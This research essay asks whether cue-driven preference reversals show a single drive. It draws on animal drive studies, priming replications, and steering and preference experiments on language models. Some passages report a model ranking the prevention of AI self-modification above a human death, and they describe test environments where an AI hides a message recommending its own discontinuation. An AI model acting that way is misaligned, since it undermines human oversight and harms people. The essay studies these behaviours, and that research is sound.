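# Do behaviour reversals shared across many cues show a single underlying drive?

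## Cues, reversals, drives and beliefs

People, animals and language models sometimes reverse their preference between the same two options when the setting changes. Psychologists explain some of these reversals by drives such as hunger and thirst, which alter how much an animal wants food or water. AI researchers now face a similar puzzle with trained networks. If many unrelated cues push a system's behaviour the same way, perhaps they all activate a single internal state. Or perhaps they change what the system believes without changing what it wants.

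Suppose a bicycle courier begins each shift by choosing between two jobs. The safe job pays $40. The risky job pays $100 if the customer is at home to sign for the parcel, and nothing otherwise. On an ordinary day the courier takes the safe job. But the courier takes the risky job when a countdown clock runs beside the offers, when dance music is playing in the depot, or when the dispatcher uses the courier's nickname. None of these cues affects the pay or whether the customer is at home.

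The clock, the music and the nickname are *cues*, features of the context that can change an agent's choice without changing the options themselves. A *reversal* is a switch from preferring A to preferring B when someone adds or removes a cue. If an agent's choices vary, it prefers the option it picks more than half the time. The courier shows three reversals, all towards risk.

Suppose the $40 is worth 1 to the courier and the $100 is worth *v*. If the courier thinks the chance that the customer is at home is *p*, the risky job is worth *p* × *v* on average, and the courier should take it whenever that product is above 1. Suppose that on an ordinary day *p* is 0.5 and *v* is 1.5. The risky job is then worth 0.75, so the courier takes the safe one. Now suppose the clock makes the courier want big wins more, so that *v* rises to 2.2. The risky job is then worth 1.1, and the choice reverses.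 A *drive* would have caused this reversal. A drive is an internal state that changes how much an agent wants some kind of outcome, and so affects many behaviours at once.

The courier might instead take the clock as a sign of a public holiday, when more people are at home. Then *p* rises to 0.7, *v* stays at 1.5, the product is 1.05, and the choice reverses just the same. This is a *belief change*, in which what the agent takes to be true or likely changes but its wants do not. Someone who sees only which job the courier takes can tell which side of 1 the product falls on, but not the values of *p* and *v*.

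### Drives in animals and people

*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes how psychologists from 1900 to the 1970s mostly thought of a drive as an unpleasant state that an animal acts to end. Experiments in the 1960s challenged this view. Electrical stimulation at certain sites in rats' brains made them start eating or drinking, so it seemed to switch on hunger or thirst, yet the rats worked eagerly to get more of it, which they should not have done if those states were simply unpleasant. Berridge thinks hunger acts mostly by making food more attractive. A rat typically does not eat more when it returns to a place where it has often been hungry, but a cue it has learned to associate with eating while hungry can make it eat even when it is full. The definition of a drive above follows this later view, in that a drive changes what an outcome is worth to the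 agent and need not be unpleasant.

Some treatments for Parkinson's disease can affect many behaviours at once. Some newer drugs for the disease directly stimulate the brain's dopamine receptors, and Berridge reports that 15% or more of the patients who take them develop compulsions to gamble, shop, have sex or pursue a hobby. Many patients with one of these compulsions develop a second or third, and the compulsions typically fade when doctors reduce the dose. A separate new belief about each activity would be an odd explanation for this pattern.

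Salt is an even clearer example, because a drive reverses the choice while belief stays the same. Rats normally avoid strong salt but seek it out when they are short of sodium. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020), a paper on the brain's action-selection circuits, notes that this happens even the first time an animal is short of sodium, before it has had a chance to relearn salt's value. In one experiment that Berridge describes, rats learned that a lever signalled a disgusting taste, as salty as the Dead Sea, and the lever repelled them. When they experienced salt hunger for the first time, the lever attracted them at once. They had learned nothing new about the lever or the salt, so in the courier's terms *v* jumped while *p* stayed the same.

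### Why one reversal shows little

Few reversals come with a history as well controlled as that. *Histamine and motivation* (2012) gives the standard reason for positing drives, which is that an animal in exactly the same context will do one thing now and perhaps the opposite later. A fixed link between stimulus and response can't account for this, so something inside the animal must vary. That seems right, but what varies could be a belief rather than a drive.

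Besides drives and beliefs, a shift of attention or chance could also explain a reversal. The clock might draw the courier's eye to the side of the board where the $100 job hangs, so that the courier never properly weighs the $40 job. This would leave both *p* and *v* unchanged. Or the clock might have no effect. If the courier picks the risky job on 40% of days regardless of the clock, an observer who watches one day without the clock and one day with it will see a switch from safe to risky 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4).

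Experimenters can deal with noise more easily in a language model, since they can put the same question thousands of times and alter one thing. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes tests of this kind on GPT, Gemini and Claude models. Its researchers changed a single factor in each scenario, for example the gender that a name suggests or the role of the person deciding, and held the rest constant. In the models' web interfaces, each prompt needed a fresh session, because a model that has already answered once tends to keep its next answer consistent with the last. (Another of their factors, the probability of an outcome, alters the options themselves and so is not a cue in the sense used here.)

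Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, compared such effects directly with noise. They had five models choose between pairs of countries (which has better vibes, which is more democratic), either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. For Llama-3.3-70B, swapping one of these settings for another shifted the choices significantly in 37% of comparisons. Rewording the question did so in 10%, and changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, did so in 5%, about what chance would give at the usual significance threshold.

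Some of the significant shifts that Trhlik and colleagues found were clearly reversals. In a second experiment, on how models rank outcomes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay. With a vlog script it did so for two regions, and in the other three settings for none. The model may have a drive for self-preservation that school essays bring out, or it may just as well have inferred a different reader, who expects a different sort of answer. Trhlik and colleagues left it to future work to separate changed preferences from changed inferences about the user.

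### Wants that depend on context

Shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed in 2022 to explain how people come to have values, gives a reason to expect that cues will sometimes change wants. According to the theory, the brain's reward system strengthens whatever computations led up to a reward, making them more likely to run again in similar situations. When a baby sips apple juice, for example, the sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens the thinking that got the baby to the juice. Over many repetitions, these computations build up into a "shard", a bundle of influences on decisions that all steer towards the same kind of thing. A shard is most active in situations like those in which the rewards came. Learned values are therefore contextually activated, meaning that which of an agent's many values affect a decision depends on what is in front of it or on its mind.

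Turner and Pope give the example of a shopper who avoids the sweets aisle so as not to be tempted. An agent with a fixed weighting of sweets against health would have no reason to do this, because seeing the sweets would not change its choice. Avoiding the aisle makes sense if seeing the sweets will strengthen the shopper's desire for them, and the shopper knows this. The shopper need not be wrong about anything or learn anything in the aisle.

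If values work like this, a cue-triggered reversal shows one learned want giving way to another. Recording which cues cause reversals could then help people learn what values training has given a network. But shard theory doesn't by itself predict one drive behind many cues. The courier's clock, music and nickname might all trigger the same shard, or they might activate three small shards, each with its own history of rewards, that happen to favour the same job. The theory is also quite speculative. Turner and Pope admit that they can't yet satisfactorily explain why an offer of money now should activate different shards from an offer of money later, and critics have objected that personality traits are too heritable for values to come mainly from simple rewards.

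An agent's choices can reverse even when its wants stay the same. A driver who cares only about getting home as soon as possible takes the motorway at noon but the back roads at five, because traffic has changed how long each route takes. Before counting a reversal as evidence about wants, researchers therefore have to check that the cue changes neither the options nor the agent's beliefs about them.

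This check can be delicate, as it is for the small network that Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023; senior author Turner). The network had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay near the top-right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances in the maze predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One was the straight-line distance from the fork in the path to the cheese, which helped predict the outcome even after accounting for the number of steps the network would have to take.

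That is strange behaviour for an agent whose only goal is to reach cheese by a short route, since cheese just behind a wall can still be a long walk away. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual nearness activates the pursuit of cheese, much as shard theory would predict. Their reading is reasonable, but a network that used straight-line distance as a rough estimate of walking distance would also behave this way, and its mistake would be a false belief about how far away the cheese is.

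### Directions and steering in language models

Researchers can look inside a network, which they can't do with a courier. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, its *activations*, which it updates layer by layer to predict what comes next. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *direction* is a vector in that space along which some property of the model's processing varies, such as how cheerful the text is.

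The usual way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. Researchers collect a set of prompts that express the property and a set that do not, run the model on both, and average the activations over each set:

$$d = \bar{x}_{\text{with}} - \bar{x}_{\text{without}}$$

Features that vary randomly from prompt to prompt tend to cancel out in the averages, so *d* mostly reflects systematic differences between the two sets, including unintended ones. *Steering* means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, to see how behaviour changes. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives the operation as *x* + α*d*, where *x* is the original activation and α sets the steering strength.

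Steering can change a model's choices. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions. They computed a direction for each emotion by averaging the model's activations over its stories and subtracting the mean across all the emotions. They then had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and scored each activity with the Elo system used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model processed the names of half the activities raised their scores by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, a gain of 212 points turns an even contest into one that the stronger side wins about 77% of the time.

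In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) worked with choices much like the courier's, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000. They first built a direction from the average difference between words about risk and words about safety, but it had little effect on which gambles the model Gemma-2-9B chose. They then fitted a direction to the model's own choices among gambles, and this one did change what it chose. So a direction that distinguishes talk of risk from talk of safety need not control risk-taking.

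Zhu and colleagues also used directions from the same procedure, at a different layer, to shift the model's ratings of how risky various real-world events are. The ambiguity in the courier example therefore also applies inside the network. Adding a direction that makes a model gamble more could be raising the value it places on the prize or lowering its estimate of the danger, and we can't tell which from the gambles alone.

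Steering is also unreliable. Earlier work had found that it succeeded for some behaviours, failed for others, and could even have the opposite of the intended effect on individual prompts. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, therefore tested it on 36 sets of two-option questions. It was more reliable when the activation differences from separate training examples pointed in similar directions, which a single example could not have shown. When they pointed in many directions, their average represented none of them well.

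Something similar may be true of the courier. Chance becomes a much worse explanation as more cues produce reversals. A courier who takes the risky job on a random 40% of days would have a safe day without cues and then a risky day under each of the three cues only about 4% of the time (0.6 × 0.4³), against 24% for a single reversal. But an appetite for big wins would produce all three reversals, and so would three unconnected habits. A belief that it is a public holiday would also produce them, if the courier associates clocks, music and nicknames with holidays. This leaves open what many reversals in the same direction add to one, once chance is ruled out.

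## The argument from many cues to one drive

An observer who sees a clock, some dance music and a nickname each tip the courier towards the risky job may decide that all three arouse one appetite for big wins. Stated in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The reversals are real, and the cues are independent of one another.
2. The cues' effects lie on a common axis, meaning a single dimension along which the effects of all the cues on all the behaviours can be placed.
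3. A common axis indicates one internal variable that all the cues act through.
4. That variable is a drive and not a belief.

Real reversals give the argument something to explain, and independence ensures that the observer has more than one of them. If the depot only plays music while the clock is running, or if the clock and the music both work on the courier simply by being loud, the observer has found one cue and counted it twice. (Independent cues can still share an effect. That is the very thing the argument sets out to explain.)

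The argument needs a common axis because cues can easily agree about one choice by chance. A cue that affects the choice of job can only push the courier towards one job or the other. If each cue were equally likely to push either way, three unrelated cues would agree one time in four. Their agreement would be much more striking if all three also made the courier bet on football and overtake on bends, and changed these behaviours in the same proportions.

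The argument so far concerns only what the courier does and in which setting. The next step infers an internal variable from the common axis, and the last premise identifies that variable as a drive. This last premise can be false even if the rest of the argument holds, because a belief that it is a public holiday might also produce a common axis.

Experiments can show whether reversals are real and whether they share an axis. Inferring a single underlying drive from them takes a separate argument, and psychologists worked out the standard version for thirst.

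### Miller's count

In 1959 the psychologist Neal Miller considered three ways to make a rat thirsty. An experimenter can withhold water for some hours, feed the rat dry food, or inject it with salt solution. The experimenter can then measure how fast the rat presses a bar for water, how much it drinks, or how much bitter quinine the water must contain before the rat stops drinking. Connecting each manipulation directly to each measure takes nine links. If instead every manipulation raises a single variable, thirst, and thirst raises every measure, six links are enough, three from the manipulations to thirst and three from thirst to the measures.

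With *m* manipulations and *n* measures, the comparison is between *m* × *n* links and *m* + *n*, so the single variable saves

$$mn - (m+n) = (m-1)(n-1) - 1$$

links. Ten manipulations and ten measures need 100 direct links but only 20 through a single variable. Two by two needs four links either way, so the variable saves nothing. And when there is only one measure, the variable costs an extra link, however many manipulations there are.

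Three cues and one choice need three links without an appetite for big wins and four with it. On Miller's count, the courier's three reversals therefore give the observer in the depot no reason to posit the appetite, and neither would thirty more cues that affected the same choice. The observer has to look for evidence in other behaviours.

Counting links slightly understates the saving, though. Suppose each link has a strength, and a manipulation's effect on a measure is the strength of the link into thirst multiplied by the strength of the link out. Doubling every strength into thirst and halving every strength out of it would leave all the effects unchanged, so only five of the six numbers are free. In general the saving in free numbers is (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1), which is 1 for a two-by-two experiment. With a single variable, if dry food increases drinking twice as much as an injection of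 salt does, it must also increase bar-pressing twice as much. A two-by-two experiment could therefore count against a single variable of this simple kind, even though the variable saves no links.

Some of Miller's links are easy to demonstrate. In *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule*, Verplanck and Hayes describe an experiment with 48 rats that had free access to water but no food for almost 21 hours a day. For the next hour, some rats got dry food without water and others got nothing. When all of them were then offered water, the rats that had eaten drank an average of 10.6 grams in an hour over 25 days, and the others drank 1.4 grams. Dry food clearly makes rats drink, but showing that each link exists doesn't show that they all act through a single drive.

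### A summary or a real state

In 1948 the psychologists Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl distinguished two things a theorist might mean by a word like "thirst". It might be a summary of observed relationships, which they called an *intervening variable*. Such a variable has no content beyond those relationships, so the theorist cannot be wrong if the relationships hold. Or the word might refer to a real process or entity that nobody has observed, which they called a *hypothetical construct*. In that case the theorist could be wrong even if every observed relationship held.

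Electrical resistance, taken simply as the ratio of voltage to current, is a summary. The claim that moving electrons carry the current is about something real, and it could have been false even though the ratio came out the same. (Later writers often use "intervening variable" for both.)

Learning theorists of the time often defined drives in the first way. Verplanck and Hayes report fair agreement among them that a drive is an intervening variable, tied to particular operations. The experimenter deprives the animal of something for a stated time, then measures behaviour that varies with the length of the deprivation. A third operation, satiation, is implicit and usually means letting the animal eat or drink until it stops. This definition does not require the drive to correspond to a state of the rat's brain.

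Miller's count supports a variable of this modest sort. Suppose an observer gives each of the courier's cues a boldness score, and the scores predict job choices, football bets and overtaking. The scores would be a good summary even if the clock worked by raising the courier's pulse, the music by bringing back a lucky night at a casino, and the nickname by appealing to vanity. Using fewer links makes a description shorter, but the shorter description can be accurate even if it doesn't correspond to any one thing inside the courier.

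The four-premise argument has a stronger conclusion than this. A drive, as defined here, is an internal state, so the conclusion is that it exists in the way electrons do. Establishing that requires evidence we would not expect if the drive were only a summary. For instance, the state might outlast the cue, or an experimenter might be able to change it directly with no cue present.

### What a shared internal variable predicts

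In *Black box inference*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (1998) proposed a way to test a model that has such a variable against one that does not. He applied it to a conditioning experiment in which the effects of training generalised across responses, and to an experiment on whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the ability to think about what others see, know or want.

Such a test cannot work with only one stimulus and one response. Sober (2018) explains in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* that data on how often the response follows the stimulus cannot distinguish a direct link from a chain with an internal state in the middle. With two responses, a shared internal state and separate direct links can predict different data. If the stimulus causes an internal state that causes both responses, the causal path forks inside the animal, whereas if the stimulus causes each response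 separately, the path forks at the stimulus.

Some invented numbers for the courier show why. Suppose the clock arouses an appetite for big wins on 60% of the days when it is running. When the appetite is aroused, the courier takes the risky job with probability 0.9 and, independently, bets on football with probability 0.9. Otherwise each probability is 0.2. Over all clock days, the courier then takes the risky job 62% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) and bets 62% of the time. But the two go together. The courier does both on

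$$0.6 \times 0.9^2 + 0.4 \times 0.2^2 \approx 0.50$$

of clock days. If the clock instead affected the two behaviours through separate links, each with its own independent noise, the courier would do both on only 38% of those days (0.62 × 0.62). Averages for each behaviour taken alone are the same in both cases, so an observer who recorded only those would miss the difference.

Averages alone cannot provide this kind of evidence, but it has limits. A good night's sleep, unrelated to the clock, might make the courier bolder in both respects. The observer would have to rule out such outside causes before attributing the correlation to something the clock arouses. The test can also miss a real appetite. If the clock aroused it every time, the courier would do both things on 81% of clock days, which is 0.9 × 0.9, so the two behaviours would not be correlated.

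Sober applies the idea to chimpanzees by combining two experiments on whether they conceal visual and auditory information from others. On the mind-reading hypothesis, a single internal variable causes both responses. On the rival hypothesis, the chimpanzee only reads behaviour, and the two responses share no such variable. *Snipping or Editing?*, a paper on the same debate, notes that both models contain intervening variables. The same seems true of models of the courier. Few people would deny that something happens inside the courier when the clock starts, so the serious alternative to one internal variable is several internal variables.

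### Trading fit against parameters

Another way to compare one variable with several is to ask which model will predict new data better. Sober, in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, uses a result by the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike. A model with more adjustable parameters (numbers that the researcher sets to match the data) will generally fit the data in hand more closely. But some of what it fits is accident, which will not recur. Akaike proved that, under fairly general assumptions, one can estimate without bias how well a model will predict new data by calculating

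$$\log \Pr(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting version of the model}) - k,$$

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. This is the Akaike Information Criterion, or AIC. In the form given here, a higher score is better, and each extra parameter must raise the log-probability of the data by more than 1 to be worth having.

Sober's example comes from experiments in which Brian Hare and colleagues watched low-ranking chimpanzees decide whether to go for food while a dominant chimpanzee was present. In one experiment, the low-ranking animals preferred food behind an opaque barrier, which the dominant could not see, to food in the open. They showed no such preference when the barrier was transparent. Low-ranking animals also took food more often when the dominant had been absent while the food was being hidden, even if a different dominant had been watching.

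A low-ranking chimpanzee might have a separate belief for each kind of situation, about whether there is an opaque barrier, whether there is a transparent barrier, and whether the dominant was there when the food was placed. Sober's model of this has six parameters, since each belief and its opposite gets its own probability of taking the food. Alternatively, all the situations might affect a single belief about whether the dominant saw the food. That model has two parameters, one probability for "saw" and one for "did not see". The first model has four more parameters, so it gets the better score only if it makes the data more than *e*⁴, or about 55, times as probable.

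Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six situations has 50 trials. The low-ranking animals take the food 34 and 30 times in the two situations where the dominant has not seen it, and 20, 22, 17 and 21 times in the four where the dominant has. The shared-belief model fits these results with probabilities of 0.64 and 0.40. The six-parameter model matches every result exactly, but this raises the log-probability of the data by only about 0.9, so the shared-belief model scores about 3 points better.

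If the first two results had been 42 and 22, the shared-belief model would still have estimated 0.64, but it would have fitted much worse. The extra parameters in the model with separate beliefs would then have raised the log-probability by almost 10, enough for that model to win clearly. A model with one internal variable therefore predicts that situations which look quite different will have nearly the same effect. Each new kind of situation makes the comparison more decisive, because it adds parameters to the model with separate beliefs and gives the shared-belief model another chance to fail.

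A win on AIC does not by itself establish a real internal state, because the score estimates predictive accuracy. Sober stresses that a model known to be false can be expected to predict better than one known to be true. He calls this an instrumentalist approach, meaning that it treats models as tools for prediction. He is more of a realist about a model whose parameters have been given specific values, since AIC also estimates how close that version is to the truth. Hayley Clatterbuck, who has written on causal models of mind-reading, is more cautious. She holds that model selection shows the advantages of including intervening variables in a model but gives no method of testing for them.

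A model with few parameters can also describe a system with many causes. Sober gives an example from genetics, in which many genes affect whether an organism survives to adulthood, and each "plus" version of a gene raises the chance by the same amount. That model needs only two parameters, a baseline and the size of the increase, however many genes there are. Similarly, the clock, the music and the nickname might affect the courier by entirely separate routes that happen to have equal effects, and a model with very few parameters would describe them well. So inferring one internal variable from a common axis requires, in addition to the parameter count, an assumption that separate routes would be unlikely to have such similar effects. Sober also points out that some assumptions make the data more likely if there is a common cause, while others make them more likely if there are separate causes,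 and that which assumptions hold is an empirical matter.

The chimpanzee case bears on the fourth premise because its shared variable is a belief. Sober assumes throughout that low-ranking chimpanzees want food and want to avoid punishment by dominants. These wants stay fixed while different situations change what the chimpanzees believe a dominant has seen. Yet in his diagram, as in Miller's, many circumstances lead to one internal state, which leads to action. He even refers readers to a discussion of thirst by the psychologist Andrew Whiten. If the same reasoning yields a drive in rats and a belief in chimpanzees, we can't use it to tell a drive from a belief. Psychologists call the rats' variable thirst because of what they already know about water and bodies.

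### When the measures disagree

It is debatable whether even thirst is a single variable. In *Unitary Drives* (1959), the British ethologist Robert Hinde objected that measures of a supposed single drive often disagree. If one variable controls bar-pressing, drinking and tolerance of quinine, a manipulation that raises one of them should raise the others. When it doesn't, the word "drive" may cover several processes that need separate explanations.

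Experiments on rats had already produced disagreements of this kind, including one in Miller's own work on hunger. Rats with damage to part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, ate until they were grossly obese but failed to show other signs of hunger. An experimenter who weighed only the food they ate would have thought the damage made them hungrier. Miller concluded that researchers should use a variety of measures.

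Verplanck and Hayes found something similar for thirst. For 21 hours, they gave 12 rats both food and water, only one of these, or neither. After another half hour with nothing, they measured how much each rat drank in the next hour. Every rat went through every combination of conditions, and the averages were as follows.

| Available for the previous 21 hours | Water drunk when offered water alone | Water drunk when offered water and food |
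|---|---|---|
| Food and water | 3.20 g | 4.77 g |
| Food only | 14.00 g | 15.85 g |
| Water only | 1.08 g | 7.26 g |
| Neither | 4.18 g | 10.05 g |

When offered water alone, rats deprived of both food and water did not drink significantly more than undeprived rats. When food was also available, they drank about twice as much as undeprived rats. Judged by how much they drank, then, they were thirsty only when food was present. Verplanck and Hayes suggest that intense hunger holds back drinking, and perhaps thirst itself.

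The rats deprived only of food are a harder case, because they drank less than the undeprived rats when offered water alone but more when food was available too. If both measures rise whenever thirst rises, they can't rank two groups of rats in opposite orders, as they do here. Measures of a single variable can differ in other ways. One might level off before another, for example, as drinking must when the stomach is full.

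The dispute didn't end with Hinde's paper, and the journal that published it, *Animal Behaviour*, carried a defence of unitary drives in 1972. For these particular data, a defender has quite a good reply, which is that the second test raises thirst while measuring it. Dry food makes rats thirsty, and hungry rats eat a lot of it when they can. In the test hour when both food and water were available, the rats that had lacked only food ate 8.68 grams, compared with 3.60 grams for the undeprived rats.

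The same idea explains most of the table. Rats that had eaten dry food for 21 hours with nothing to drink would be very thirsty. Rats that had gone without both food and water would be much less thirsty until they started eating. On this account, there may be a single thirst after all, and we need not assume that hunger suppresses it.

The obese rats are harder to explain. Perhaps the damage affected whatever ends a meal but not whatever makes a rat seek food. The amount eaten would then depend on both, making it a poor measure of hunger. This is plausible, but it preserves the idea of a single hunger drive only by adding a second variable.

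Repairs like these weaken the case for a single variable by Miller's own standard, the number of links it saves. In his three-by-three scheme it saves three, so a theorist who adds three more to explain why the measures disagree loses the whole saving. In a ten-by-ten scheme it saves 80, so a good many exceptions would still leave a saving. The best model may also depend on its purpose. Sober discusses a food-sharing experiment whose pooled results suggested that chimpanzees care only about themselves, though two of the six animals showed possible signs of altruism. He sees no paradox in using one model to predict the group and another to predict individuals. Similarly, a single thirst variable might best predict roughly how much rats will drink after many different treatments, while separate links would better explain why a particular hungry rat ignores its water bottle.

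## Whether the reversals are real and the cues independent

Even researchers who disagree about thirst agree that dry food makes rats drink, and the effect is large enough to see without statistics. Pictures, stories and changes of wording usually affect choices much less, and some of the best-known effects did not appear when other researchers repeated the experiments.

### Counting cues

Cues are *independent* if they differ in wording, source and surface form, and if matched versions that lack the supposed meaning have no effect. Source matters because if the same dispatcher starts the clock, puts on the music and uses the nickname, the courier could be responding only to the dispatcher's mood.

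A matched version of a cue keeps everything except the feature thought to cause the reversal. For the countdown clock, it might be an ordinary wall clock that is just as large and loud. If the courier also takes the risky job beside that clock, the countdown isn't causing the reversal, though the ticking might be. In practice nobody can show that a matched version has exactly zero effect, so it is more useful to test whether the full cue has a much larger effect than its match.

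Paraphrases fail this test. Suppose an experimenter writes "hurry, this offer closes soon" in ten ways, and all ten tip the courier towards risk. If the effects of any two versions have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* versions is only as informative as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent cues. With ten paraphrases and a correlation of 0.9, that comes to 1.1 cues. A hundred paraphrases would give 1.11.

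*Alignment Revisited* uses ten versions of each general question, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and combines the ten answers into a single estimate of how often a model favours a given principle. Paraphrasing is worthwhile because it shows that a result doesn't depend on one particular sentence, but it doesn't add cues.

### Photographs, stories and the mating motive

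Psychologists have already argued from many cues to one underlying drive in people. Griskevicius and Kenrick (2013), in *Fundamental motives*, proposed that humans have seven evolved social motives, including protecting oneself, gaining status and acquiring a mate. On their account, meeting an attractive person, seeing a picture of one or imagining a romantic encounter can each activate the mating motive, which then changes many preferences at once.

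Some of these changes would be reversals. Griskevicius and Kenrick report that people who have watched a romantic programme are drawn to products advertised as unique and put off by the same products when they are advertised as popular, while a crime programme has the opposite effect. They also report that the mating motive removes loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and can reverse it in men.

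*Blatant Benevolence and Conspicuous Consumption* (Griskevicius, Tybur and colleagues, 2007) describes a typical experiment. In its first study, half of the 159 students saw photographs of three attractive people of the opposite sex, chose the most desirable, and spent up to three minutes writing about a perfect first date with that person. The other half saw a photograph of an ordinary street and wrote about the best weather for walking along it. Everyone then said how much of an imaginary $5,000 they would spend on things like a watch, a car or a holiday in Europe, and how many hours they would volunteer for good causes. Across four experiments, the romantic task made men willing to spend more on showy luxuries but not on necessities, and made women more helpful in public but not in private.

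The street task partly matches the romantic task, since both groups looked at something, imagined it and wrote about it, but the street contains no people. The romantic task might have worked by making students more sociable or more excited. A control task about planning an evening with a friend would have been a better test of romance in particular.

The bigger problem became whether there was an effect at all. In *Romance, risk, and replication*, Shanks, Vadillo and colleagues (2015) combined the published results on spending and risk-taking in a meta-analysis, then ran eight experiments of their own. The meta-analysis covered the 43 effects that the original researchers had predicted across 15 articles, whether or not those effects were significant.

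Small experiments give noisy results, so their estimates should scatter widely on both sides of the true effect. But if researchers published only significant results, the smallest published studies would report the largest effects, because an experiment with 20 people per group needs a difference of about 0.64 standard deviations to reach significance, while one with 200 per group needs only about 0.2. Shanks and colleagues found this pattern, which was very unlikely to arise by chance (*p* < 0.0001). They concluded that researchers had left out unsuccessful results, or tried several analyses until one came out significant, or both.

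None of the eight new experiments, with over 1,600 participants in total, reproduced the original effects. *Still No Evidence that Risk-Taking and Consumer Choices can be Primed* (Shanks and Vadillo, 2019) describes some of them in more detail. One repeated earlier experiments on sexual risk-taking and gambling almost exactly, with about three times as many people, and found none of the original effects, which had been around 0.8 standard deviations. Another was preregistered and had 650 participants. They were loss-averse overall, so the measure was working, but the 222 who saw the romantic material were no less loss-averse than the 222 in the control group.

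In a separate check, though, the romantic material did increase people's desire for a partner, by 0.41 standard deviations. So the cue does seem to have changed a want, without this having much influence on what people would buy or risk. The wide influence expected of a drive failed to replicate.

### The reply, and the reply to the reply

In a 2018 defence, Jill Sundie, Kenrick and two colleagues argued that romantic cues work only in the right conditions, and that the replications had included older and non-heterosexual participants, many of whom took part online. They also thought the new romantic material might be too weak, since an earlier version had produced a huge increase in sexual arousal. They objected to the choice of 43 effects as well, and when they included all 144 effects in the same articles, the suspicious pattern mostly went away.

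Shanks and Vadillo answered most of this well. Only 12 of the 235 participants in one pair of experiments identified as homosexual, and leaving them out didn't change the results. Seven of the 15 original studies hadn't mentioned screening for orientation either. Arousal and desire for a partner are different measures, so a larger effect on one doesn't show that one set of pictures was stronger than the other.

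Their answer about the 144 effects is that nobody had predicted many of the extra ones. For example, one study tested whether sexual images change how long a future delay seems, and included a line-length task to check that the images didn't alter perception in general. Researchers have no reason to hide a null result on a task like that, so adding such results makes the bias harder to detect but doesn't remove it.

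Shanks and Vadillo showed this with a simulation in which romance has no effect. They simulated 1,000 experiments, kept the significant positive results (about 25), and mixed in 100 unfiltered ones. The standard test detected the bias only 32% of the time. When they reanalysed the 144 real effects with a statistical model that allows for missing results, the average fell from 0.24 standard deviations to 0.12.

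An effect of 0.12 is small, but its 95% interval, 0.04 to 0.19, excludes zero. The replications can't rule out an effect of that size, because an experiment would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the largest replication had 222. They do count against the large effects in the original papers. With an effect of 0.12, a random person from the romantic group would outscore a random person from the control group about 53% of the time, which is a very small difference for a supposedly fundamental motive to produce.

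Positive results have continued to appear. Shanks and Vadillo themselves mention a successful preregistered study from 2017. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Mating Induction on Men's Financial Risk-Taking*, found in two experiments that romantic cues increased financial risk-taking, but only among men who had never been in a committed relationship. They call the general link "well-accepted", which seems too strong after eight failed replications. Dolan (2025), in *Men exhibit stronger sunk cost bias than women*, reports that romantic cues made men more likely than women to persist with a bad investment. Each result might be right, but each adds a new condition or a new behaviour. The theory most needs a large, preregistered replication of the earlier results by many laboratories, as Shanks and Vadillo proposed.

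This case matters for the argument about drives because the published results looked so much like evidence for a single drive. Replication Index's *Replicability Report No.2* (2016) describes cues ranging from subliminal images to several minutes of romantic daydreaming. The measures ranged from purchases to attitudes to risk, and nearly all the results agreed with the theory. Yet if researchers tend to publish only results in the direction they predicted, the published results will agree in direction even without cheating, whether or not the cues have anything in common. Discover Magazine suggested that the researchers were probably misled by their own biases, in a scientific culture that rewards positive results.

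Even a real average effect wouldn't guarantee that cues agree. A recent meta-analysis of priming in general estimated an average effect of 0.291 standard deviations after one correction for bias. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) distinguishes the uncertainty about that average from the range of effects to expect in a new study, which it describes as very wide and including negative effects. If true effects had an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4, for instance, about 23% of new cues would have the opposite effect.

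### Twelve factors in eleven settings

With language models, experimenters can vary many cues at once and report every result. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute did this on an unusually large scale in *Propensity Inference*. They preregistered their plan and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

The paper introduces 11 environments in which a model can take an "unsanctioned" action, meaning one that humans would disapprove of. In one, an AI assistant chooses which messages a chief executive sees, and hiding a message that recommends discontinuing the AI counts as unsanctioned. In another, a user asks for an email opposing a rushed purchase of computer chips, and the unsanctioned action is failing to send it. The 11 environments are variations on six scenarios, so they offer fewer than 11 independent tests.

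The team then varied 12 factors. It called six of them strategic because they affect whether the unsanctioned action would make sense as a way to achieve the AI's goals.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| A stated goal for the AI | Instructions about avoiding misaligned actions |
| A conflict between the AI's goal and the humans' goals | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
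| A threat to replace or restrict the AI | Instructions on how to reason |
| Human review of the AI's actions | The amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | The date |
| Whether humans can see the AI's reasoning | The name of the tag around the reasoning |

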